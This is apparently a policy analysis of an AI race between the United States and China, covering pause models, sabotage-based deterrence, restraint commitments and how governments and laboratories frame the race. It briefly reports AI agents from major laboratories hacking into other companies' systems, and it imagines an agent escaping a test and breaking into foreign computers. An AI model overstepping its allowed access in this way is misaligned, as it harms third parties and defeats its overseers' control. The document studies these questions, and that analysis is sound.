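The standard objection to a moratorium is that no state would keep to it. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that a one-sided ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes him and tries to show that two selfish states could both prefer to stop. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

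In one model, a leading state and a follower each choose whether to race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, an assumption based loosely on surveys of AI researchers, while pausing carries none. The outcome depends most on the harm from losing control, measured as a multiple of the value of a safe win. That harm and the size of the lead determine whether both states pause, both race, or could settle on either outcome, depending on how much they trust each other. If the leader is far enough ahead, it may pause while the follower races to catch up.

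Their formulas show how high the cost has to be for a state to pause. In a winner-takes-all contest between two evenly matched states, with little uncertainty about the technology, each will pause if the other does once the cost passes about 1.6 times the value of winning. Each will pause while its rival races only if the cost is above about 8.9 times that value. Between those thresholds, a state will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. If one state instead has a lead that would make it 73% likely to win if both behaved alike, it will match a pause once the cost passes about 0.4 times the value of winning, but the follower will do so only above 2.8 times. If this is roughly right, Beijing's view of how dangerous superintelligence is matters more than Washington's.

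A pause in the model still ends with one state getting superintelligence, though safely, so it is closer to a slow race than to a ban. The model also has no option to carry on with more care, which most governments would probably try first. Roussel and colleagues list this among their limitations, along with the absence of domestic politics and the assumption of only two players. They expect that adding more countries would make a moratorium harder to sustain.

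Rendall and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see the danger as serious. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which had over 30,000 signatures, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit that year, and the safety institutes that followed. These show that worry has spread, but not that leaders now fear losing control more than losing the race. President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, suggests the opposite.

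### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues also fear preventive attack, but they try to use that fear for deterrence. They call deterrence by threat of sabotage "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM).

Deterrence starts with intelligence agencies watching the rival's laboratories and data centres for signs of a destabilising project. Hendrycks has suggested that one such sign would be thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people. He expects this to be visible from outside and to take months to produce superintelligence. The watching state then threatens to stop the project, and may use the threat to demand inspections. If the rival carries on, the state begins covert sabotage, for example by spoiling training runs. It then moves to open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Escalating in steps gives the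 rival a chance to back down.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents for such sabotage: American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. According to the paper, stability depends on each side being able to both see what the other is doing and disrupt it.

Critics doubt that either side could see enough of the other's AI progress for deterrence to work. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, makes this case, and David Abecassis develops it in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He points out that AI takes over research gradually, so a state could advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. By the time research is fully automated, there may be too little time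 to respond. Inspections would help, but a state needs a credible threat to obtain them, and it needs something like inspections to know when to carry it out.

Abecassis also thinks sabotage would delay a project without stopping it. Developers can restore a damaged model from its last good copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran, probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, both sides sabotage each other and continue their projects.

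Sabotage that only delays a rival might still deter it from racing. In the low-risk column of the game above, a state no longer gains by racing alone once the threat of sabotage cuts its chance of winning from 90% to about 72%. But the game leaves out the war that sabotage could start, and a state that expects sabotage only to delay its rival may be tempted to threaten something worse.

That is the main worry of Michael Mazarr, a RAND researcher, whose *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats objections that he, Rehman and Mueller raised in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). They argued that neither superpower could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that neither would have intelligence good enough to justify starting a war. Each would watch the other with near-paranoia, in what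 the three call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Nuclear deterrence kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM is a policy of striking first.

Replying to their critics in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja say they expect security officials to understand the stakes well enough to consider drastic measures. They add that if a state let AI design its own successors with little supervision, even that state's allies would be alarmed, because a loss of control would threaten them too. This is a good answer to the charge that governments would not care enough to act, but it does not help governments see what is happening inside a data centre or keep a limited attack from escalating.

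The critics' alternatives also have drawbacks. Abecassis would draw the red line much earlier, at advanced chip production or large concentrations of computing power. These are easier to monitor, but restricting them would also delay useful AI. Mazarr would have the superpowers promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while each kept up with the other and made its infrastructure harder to destroy. He assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, but admits that a single dramatic threshold could change everything. Some of the protections he recommends, such as hiding and dispersing AI facilities, would also make a treaty harder to verify.

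Middle powers have a direct interest in this dispute because they could become targets even without their own superintelligence projects. The escalating forms of sabotage described in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* include destroying the chip supply chain, much of which is in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

### Whether a leader can promise restraint

If one state gets far ahead, everyone else will depend on its promise not to abuse its position. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could make such a promise believable to adversaries that might otherwise start a preventive war. Countries too weak to threaten such a war would depend on the promise even more.

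The difficulty is that the promise must hold after the leader has become much stronger. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed. Intentions can also change, because voters elect new presidents and people who hold power are tempted by it.

Spending money to show good faith does not help much, because an aggressive leading country would spend it too. It has even more to gain from being left alone until it is strong enough. Public pledges are somewhat better because breaking them damages a country's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to foreigners, and states that America already dominated could do little about it. Patell and Guest see more promise in a deposit, where the leading country hands over assets that it gets back only if it keeps its word. Governments have little experience with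 these deposits, which might have to be enormous.

A leader could also try to make abuse impossible. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model's specification, the document that describes how it should behave, and train the model to refuse requests that violate it. At present, users can often get around such rules. Outsiders would also have to confirm that no secret model lacked these rules, and each generation of AI would have to pass them on to the next. Even then, a harmless-looking invention made with AI could be useful as a weapon. Controls built into the chips might help but could take several years to develop.

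Patell and Guest are more hopeful about the situation governments are actually in, which is less extreme. Rivals don't know whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, or whether it would use that advantage to destroy them. A few imperfect measures together might reassure rivals enough to prevent a war, and would only have to work until the rivals caught up.

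A promise to respect their survival would reassure most middle powers about the wrong danger. Canada and Japan have more reason to fear that the United States will threaten to cut off their AI in a trade dispute than that it will destroy them. The American order that cut off users of two Anthropic models in June 2026 shows that such a threat requires little force. Washington also has less reason to reassure an ally, because an ally is unlikely to start a preventive war. A deposit that the ally holds would be worth more than a pledge, but the ally would have to ask for it early, while the leader still needs something from the ally.

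## Reading how governments and laboratories frame the race

Almost everyone who speaks publicly about the race wants a government either to act on it or to leave them alone. Their claims may still be true, but this is a reason to ask which policy each claim supports and what the speaker would gain from that policy. The table briefly answers both questions for the main speakers.

| Speaker | Claim | Policy it supports | What the speaker stands to gain |
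|---|---|---|---|
| Trump administration | The country with the largest AI industry sets the rules, and there is no second place | Fewer rules, more data centres, exports of American AI | Investment, industry support, a legacy |
| Critics in Congress | Laboratories may lose control of what they build | Binding law, a pause, a ban on superintelligence | Votes from a public that wants stricter rules |
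| Chinese government | AI should help every country develop, and nobody should monopolise it | Open trade in technology, a larger role for the United Nations | Chips, customers, standing among poorer countries |
| OpenAI | Democratic AI must beat Chinese AI | Relief from state laws and copyright claims; since 2026, national safety rules | Lower costs and one set of rules |
| Anthropic | Democracies need a lead; since 2026, the leaders must also slow down | Chip controls; since 2026, outside evaluators and coordination | Competitors with fewer chips, a reputation for safety |
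| Meta | Superintelligence is arriving, but the industry need not slow down together | Voluntary restraint in how laboratories use compute | Time to catch up, and a race that rewards having billions of users |

### Washington

The Trump administration set out its case in *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, July 2025), whose full title begins "Winning the Race". According to its introduction, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". The same sentence on the government's *AI Action Plan* website has "security" in place of "military".

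This is mostly a claim about market share. An ecosystem here means chips, models, developers and customers, and having the largest one would be valuable even if nobody built superintelligence. The plan's comparison with the space race fits badly, because a market has no finishing line like the Moon landing. The policies match the commercial reading. On the day he released the plan, Trump signed orders to speed up permits for data centres and promote exports of the American "AI technology stack", a package that runs from chips to applications.

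The companies welcomed the plan, which Axios (2025) described as a green light for the industry to move as fast as it wanted in the name of global competition. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collects their praise. The chip designer Arm looked forward to faster construction of data centres and help with exports, and the head of the software company Box liked the removal of "roadblocks". This praise proves little about the government's motives, because a government that sincerely believed in the race would also want more data centres. But the companies' gains were immediate and fairly certain, while the military benefits were a forecast.

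The commercial version of the race is better for middle powers. A country that wants the largest ecosystem needs foreign customers much more than one that expects to build a decisive weapon, and those customers can bargain over terms.

#### The new name

The renaming order of 29 September 2026, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the flattering reason that today's systems far exceed what the old term envisaged. The order came five weeks before the midterm elections, and Hindustan Times gives a more political reason, that Americans had turned against AI over electricity prices and jobs. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails, and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Trump also seems to dislike the suggestion that the intelligence isn't real, since Business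 Today reported him saying that "artificial intelligence is like fake news".

At the White House that day he also said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins", and that there would probably be no second place. His order uses the term to mean AI in general, so the remark repeats his old slogan with a new term and isn't evidence of an American government project to build superintelligence.

#### The Accord

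Also on 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, and the one-page document is mainly a response to that.

IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the accord's terms at length. Each company promises internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developers intended. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator each check that the controls work, and an independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings. The signatories add that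 "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

These are sensible things for a company to do, but the Accord leaves each company to choose who checks it and how. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord has no common auditor or single testing method. The companies will work out standards among themselves. Microsoft and Amazon, which run many of the data centres that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, sent Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos to the meeting, but neither signed, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

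Because the Accord was voluntary, the companies avoided a law, at least for a while, and Trump could present an answer to the hacking incidents without restricting an industry he wants to expand. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the Accord as formalising self-regulation and reports that the signatories and their hosts already disagreed about what it meant. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

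Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Deadlines came only on 3 December, when officials met the six companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor, and announces how it will put its internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each company has minimum internal standards for those controls, and "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

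So the auditors arrive a month before the standards they will audit against are due. This may do no harm if they help write the standards, though they would then be less independent when applying them. The published dates include no requirement to show the findings to the public or to the foreign governments whose hospitals and ports use the models.

#### The two task forces

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and make sure America "continues to lead the World". Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies. The three vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research office and the agency that manages federal staff. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence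 Force'*.

The Force has 120 days to report to the president, so its report is due about 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. Its reported charter covers risks to energy, finance, transport, farming and water, and the possible harm from excessive regulation. It also covers whether laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round their safeguards. This requirement would be a change, since governments have so far learned of most incidents through voluntary disclosure by companies.

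Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", as STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reported via Reuters. But he used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, and his other comments sound more like a financial regulator's than a spy chief's. He has pointed to how regulators and banks developed risk models together. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, written when the Force began, found nothing that gave the Force a role in enforcing the Accord.

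The Justice Department set up a separate Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the task force's job is to protect American AI from foreign states, international criminal groups and fraudsters. Attorney General Todd Blanche promised to keep the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad". In this account, the danger comes from people who attack or abuse AI, and AI companies are partners to protect.

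The administration therefore talks about all three security dangers but treats them differently. It uses prosecution against misuse, export controls against Chinese dominance, and an agreement that the companies can leave at any time against loss of control. The hacking incidents make it harder to defend this voluntary agreement on the grounds that the laboratories understand their systems better than officials do and have every reason to keep them under control. The companies had the same knowledge and the same reasons before those incidents.

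#### Critics in Congress

Some Democrats also accept that superintelligence is close, but they want to stop its development. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence", and says this can't wait until 2027. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports similar alarm from Senator Bernie Sanders, who cited the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%.

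Others have narrower complaints. Representative Lori Trahan said that the Super Intelligence Force lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it was a public-relations exercise. Party interest also plays a part. Stricter rules are popular, and Engadget expects the new Democratic majorities to investigate the companies' dealings with the administration. Trump can veto bills, so a ban is unlikely to become law under him. Hearings are more likely, and they could reveal documents that foreign governments would also find useful.

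### Beijing

Chinese officials talk about AI mainly as a means of economic development that all countries should share. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, is still a good guide to this position. In it, China asks that AI "always remains under human control". It also opposes the use of "exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI development and of "technological monopolies" to disrupt supply chains. The initiative does not name the United States, but American chip controls are the obvious target. Premier Li Qiang made the same charge in Shanghai in July 2025, warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI.

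China is short of advanced chips, so free trade in technology would help it more than it would help the leader. Its companies publish strong open-weight models, and every government that adopts one is less dependent on American laboratories. The message also appeals to countries that resent being told whose equipment to buy. China is less keen on openness where it holds the advantage. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, metals used in chip-making equipment, though it suspended them a few weeks later. At home, "human control" also includes censorship, since Chinese rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values".

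Still, a self-interested complaint can be correct. The American plan does aim at "global dominance", in those words, so China hardly needs to exaggerate.

People disagree about whether China's leaders are pursuing superintelligence, but the claim that they are has been influential in Washington. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI its first recommendation. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. At the time he also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the American military. He later joined the State Department, where he launched Pax Silica.

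China's published targets are for the adoption of AI, and they resemble a plan for electrification more than a plan to build the bomb. Under the State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, new AI devices and agents are to reach over 70% use in key areas by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. China's companies are more ambitious. Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the final goal was superintelligence. Party leaders have not suppressed such talk, and they may be content to let companies try.

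China's behaviour in the chip market is perhaps better evidence of how it sees the race than its documents are. Washington allows licensed sales of Nvidia's H200, but on 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders" from China. He said China wanted to build up its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years, and thought the first to build it would dominate the world, would probably buy every good chip it could get. Forgoing them to help domestic suppliers makes more sense if it expects the contest to last decades. This evidence isn't conclusive, because China might also fear hidden functions in American chips, or get enough computing power by smuggling and renting.

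### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China both say they want to keep AI from causing an accidental crisis. As a first step, they agreed after a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for handling incidents. Both governments publicly confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), which reported no other major breakthroughs.

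The United States and China described the agreement differently. According to the White House fact sheet, the two sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" and to create a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next meeting due by November. The Chinese statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported that month in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. Even this minor difference shows how little of the text was joint.

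Some people have compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but an AI agent that escapes from a test and breaks into foreign computers may look like an ordinary cyber attack for days, and its developer may be the last to notice. The channel is also bilateral, so if such an agent shut down a port in South Korea, the South Korean government would have no right to be told what the United States or China knew.

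Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of the agreement that he gave in the interview: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

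These are very different commitments. The first would cover an air-defence system that has seconds to fire at an incoming missile, and armed drones that pick their own targets once a battle has begun. The second would allow both, as long as a person had ordered the operation. "Involved" is also vague, because an officer who approves 200 machine-selected targets in an hour is involved in all of them.

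VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reports that the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks, so the only account of it is American and comes from a treasury secretary. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that he agreed with the idea, but that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He said that China's army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, which gives it a reason to keep the limits loose, and the American military has the same reason.

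The Shenzhen understanding covers much more than a 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but it commits Beijing to nothing in writing. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published summaries of the meeting. Neither agreement can be checked by inspection, but after the 2024 meeting each side could quote the other's words back to it.

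It still has some value, because it gives the officials who run the dialogue a subject and disowning it would embarrass either president. But neither leader had to give up anything in the race. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the administration had cut back China's remote access to chips.

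### The laboratories

#### What they asked for in 2025

When the White House invited proposals for its Action Plan in early 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both said the United States had to stay ahead of China, but they asked for different things.

In its letter of March 2025, OpenAI promised "democratic AI" and described DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor that had just released a very good, cheap model, as state-controlled. It asked Washington for relief from individual states' AI laws, to speed up the construction of infrastructure, and to use more AI in government. It also asked for protection of the right to train models on copyrighted material, arguing that the race was "effectively over" if American developers lacked this right while Chinese developers could use any data they liked. Of all the policies in the two submissions, this one has the weakest connection to security. Copyright holders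 were suing OpenAI at the time, and Congress could have kept the data available by making developers pay for it.

One of OpenAI's requests was that America's closest partners ban Chinese AI equipment, such as Huawei's chips, and Chinese models that created privacy and security risks. Such models do carry risks, but the ban would also have removed OpenAI's cheapest competitors from some of its richest foreign markets.

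In its submission, also from March 2025, Anthropic forecast AI that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. On that basis, it asked the government to test models for national security risks, help laboratories guard their weights, and add 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027. It also asked for tighter chip controls, including a lower limit on the number of chips that a large middle group of countries could buy without review. India, Poland and Switzerland were in that group. Anthropic buys many chips and sells none, so restricting foreign buyers does it little harm and may even help its supply.

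Nvidia, which does sell chips, used the same premise, that America must beat China, to argue for selling chips to China. Jensen Huang maintained through 2025 that America would win by getting the whole world, China included, to build on its chips. Because the premise can support either selling China chips or withholding them, a minister who hears it from a company learns very little until the company says which policy it wants.

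#### Anthropic's change of emphasis

Amodei put the case for a democratic lead most fully in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay. He proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by scaling up quickly and denying its adversaries chips. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer to share the technology's benefits with any country that supported it. This offered middle powers something, but only if they picked a side, and he did not explain what would oblige the coalition's leaders to keep sharing once they were dominant.

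By September 2026 he was more worried about speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry". He called for external evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination among the companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed unilaterally to external evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment and Elon Musk of xAI voiced support, according to a September report by the Indian news agency ANI.

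The two essays are less contradictory than they look. In the first, a lead gives democracies power over their rivals, while in the second it could give them time to be careful, as Leopold Aschenbrenner had also argued. But the later essay depends far more on China. If Chinese laboratories are only months behind, American companies can't slow down for long unless China promises to do the same, which would require trust, or controls keep China back, which tends to destroy trust.

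Laboratory employees took up the theme in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Their interests differ somewhat from their employers'. Each signatory loses much less by signing a letter than a company loses by delaying a model, although many employees hold shares that a slower race could make less valuable.

OpenAI also changed its position on 9 September, when it called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Eighteen months earlier, its main request on regulation had been relief from state rules. The two positions are compatible, because one national law might still deliver that relief. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already praised an American order of June 2026 on frontier models. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that safety frameworks should come "through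 democratic institutions".

#### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was the main dissenter. In mid-September he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. This argument, that each company can take care individually, has some merit because a company can delay one model without an agreement that competition lawyers might attack. But a company that waits alone loses customers to those that don't, which is the problem coordination is supposed to solve.

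Zuckerberg had described his goal a year earlier in a memo called *Personal Superintelligence*, which promised everyone the technology for their own purposes. He wrote that other companies wanted to use it centrally to automate all valuable work. Karpf's unkind but plausible reading, in *Mark Zuckerberg is Out of Ideas* (2025), is that Meta would benefit if the future of AI turned out to be personal, because it has far more data about people's behaviour than OpenAI or Anthropic.

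On 22 November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that what people do over the next year will matter greatly. He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of AI that improves itself without limits. He said it was lazy to believe that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task is to make it safe. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him rejecting a "handover" of society to AI and asking the whole industry to leave its "default path".

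Wang's main evidence was a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. An Anthropic mathematician, Levent Alpöge, announced the proof on 20 November and said he had found it with the company's Claude model. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* cites reporting that independent mathematicians consider it almost certainly valid. Wang reasoned that AI research is much less demanding than such a proof, so AI would soon automate it and then speed up research in biology, weapons and economics.

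That step is open to doubt even if the proof holds. Mathematicians can check a proof on a computer, but AI researchers have to run experiments that take time and use scarce chips. Wang lists "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation" as what models still lack. Weapons programmes depend on all three, so his essay is better evidence of fast progress in software than of a decisive military advantage.

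In January 2025, when Wang ran Scale AI, a data company with Pentagon contracts, he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI war". He also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with two others. He may have changed his mind, or he may hold both views and stress a different one in his new job.

His remedies suit his employer. The day after the essay, in a post printed in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he praised Meta's safety record. He also repeated Zuckerberg's call for all laboratories to spend most of their compute on serving customers instead of on self-improving AI. Meta has billions of users to serve, and a limit on self-improvement would hurt Meta least if other companies were closer to achieving it. Outsiders can't see how a laboratory divides its chips between serving customers and self-improvement.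 The Free Press Journal notes that he does not say whether Meta is on the default path.

### Self-interest and sincere concern

The risk warning in Anthropic's leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public is poor evidence of its leaders' motives. Basu reports that the prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while sketching a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. This seems to fit the cynical view that warnings about superintelligence are advertising, because a product that might end the world sounds valuable. But American companies have to disclose serious risks to investors, who can sue if they don't, so the warning would probably be there whether Anthropic's leaders were frightened, cynical or just following legal advice.

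Statements are more informative when they go against the speaker's interests. Amodei's call to slow down made an enemy of an administration that can restrict his products and had already done so in June. It could also reduce the growth that investors in Anthropic, a $2 trillion company, are paying for. But Anthropic would be slowing down from near the front, and banks may prefer to buy from a company known for caution. On balance, the call seems to go against his interests, so he more likely than not means what he says about the danger. The same reasoning gives less support to his view of China, because the policies he favours on China do him almost no harm.

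OpenAI's record is more mixed. Altman said in September that the company would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, which would make a delayed public sale easier to afford. Meta's delay of Muse is similarly hard to interpret from outside, because companies also delay models that aren't good enough yet.

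The industry's change of tone in 2026 has two good explanations. The laboratories' own agents had broken into other companies' computers, which would alarm any honest engineer. The public had also turned hostile before an election, and companies that expect regulation usually prefer to help write it. Both explanations are probably true, sometimes of the same person. They will be easier to tell apart when an outside evaluator objects to a profitable model, because a company that only wanted a reputation for caution would be tempted to release it anyway.

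Officials have mixed motives too, and theirs receive less scrutiny. Clayton, who spoke of the risk of not being first, has agencies that would gain money and influence in a security race. He also sees secret intelligence about China that nobody outside government can check. An allied government that has an intelligence-sharing agreement with Washington can at least ask to see that intelligence before banning a Chinese model or canceling a contract on his word.

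## Checking whether the framing has changed policy

Officials can talk about a race for years without changing what they do, so the test of whether the talk matters is to look at particular measures and ask what would probably have happened without it. The American record is mixed. Security arguments led to strict controls on chips for China, which later became partly negotiable, and to one drastic order on AI models, which the government withdrew within three weeks. An advisory commission proposed a crash programme to build AGI, but a much more ordinary science programme followed.

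### From a theory to four checks

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that an issue becomes a security matter through what people say and accept about it, whether or not the danger is real. In their account, called securitisation theory, a speaker first presents something as a threat to the survival of, for example, a state. This attempt is called a securitising move. If the relevant audience accepts it, the government can take exceptional measures that it could not have justified in ordinary politics. The issue can also later return to normal bargaining.

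For a particular measure, this suggests four checks:

1. Did the security framing come first?
2. Does the government cite it in the measure?
3. Would the measure probably have come anyway, for commercial, party-political or personal reasons?
4. Did the measure last?

The third check is the hardest because nobody can observe what the government would have done without the framing. The best evidence is usually that the measure hurts the interests that might otherwise explain it, or that the government treated a similar case differently. The theory does not require the fourth check, since a measure that the government soon dropped may still have resulted from the framing. But a country that plans around such measures needs to know how long they last.

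Who the framing must persuade depends on the policy. An export rule needs the agreement of a president and a few officials, so public opinion matters less to it than to a new law. For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018. Before asking about military AI and China, they showed some respondents, chosen at random, an argument about national competition, the risk of war or humanity's common interests. Respondents tended to agree both that America should invest more in military AI and that it should work with China to avoid an arms race, and did not seem to see much conflict between the two. The survey is old, and because it measured agreement with statements, it can't show that race talk changed any policy.

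For the main cases, the four checks give these answers:

| Measure | Framing first? | Cited? | Likely anyway? | Lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls on China, October 2022 | Yes | Yes, as military rivalry | In a narrower form | Yes, but looser since 2025 |
| "Manhattan Project" for AGI, proposed November 2024 | Yes | No such programme a year later | – | – |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Yes | Yes | Probably, under another name | Too early to judge |
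| Renaming of the AI safety institutes, 2025 | Yes | In Britain; hardly in America | Probably in America | Yes |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Yes | Yes, but for a different danger | Unclear, because of an older feud | 18 days |
| Limits on GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Yes | Only in a request | Unlikely | 13 days |

### Chips for China

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department required licences to sell advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China. The security argument came before the rule. A national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, who later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, had recommended tighter controls on chip-making equipment in March 2021. Three weeks before the rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips.

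Commerce justified the rule by citing China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. It did not mention superintelligence, and OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT. An older fear of Chinese military power therefore explains the controls better than a race to superintelligence does.

Some controls would probably have come anyway, since the first Trump administration had already restricted sales to Huawei and to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. But it is hard to find a commercial motive for a rule that covered all of one of Nvidia's biggest markets. When Commerce stopped some of Nvidia's sales to China that August, the company warned investors that it could lose $400 million in one quarter.

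The Biden administration tightened the controls in 2023 and 2024, but the Trump administration has treated them as something to bargain over. In April 2025 it blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. By August it had agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which is about six times as powerful, with 25% going to the government. Under a January 2026 rule, Commerce reviews applications for such licences case by case, subject to conditions on testing and quantity, instead of presuming that it will refuse them.

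If officials believed that H200s would help China win a contest for survival, a 25% share of the price would be very poor compensation. They may have accepted Nvidia's argument that selling to China keeps it dependent on American technology, or they may simply have wanted the money and a calmer relationship with Beijing. The controls themselves stayed in place, and the November 2026 rule on data centres abroad extended them.

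In two other cases, commerce or diplomacy prevailed more clearly. In May 2025 the administration said it would rescind Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip exports to many countries and controlled the weights of advanced models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* quotes the Commerce Department as saying that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". In September 2025 the administration extended American export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, and ten days later China announced its sweeping controls on rare earths. Both governments had presented these measures as matters of national security, but after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, they suspended them for a year as part of a trade truce.

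### The Manhattan Project and the Genesis Mission

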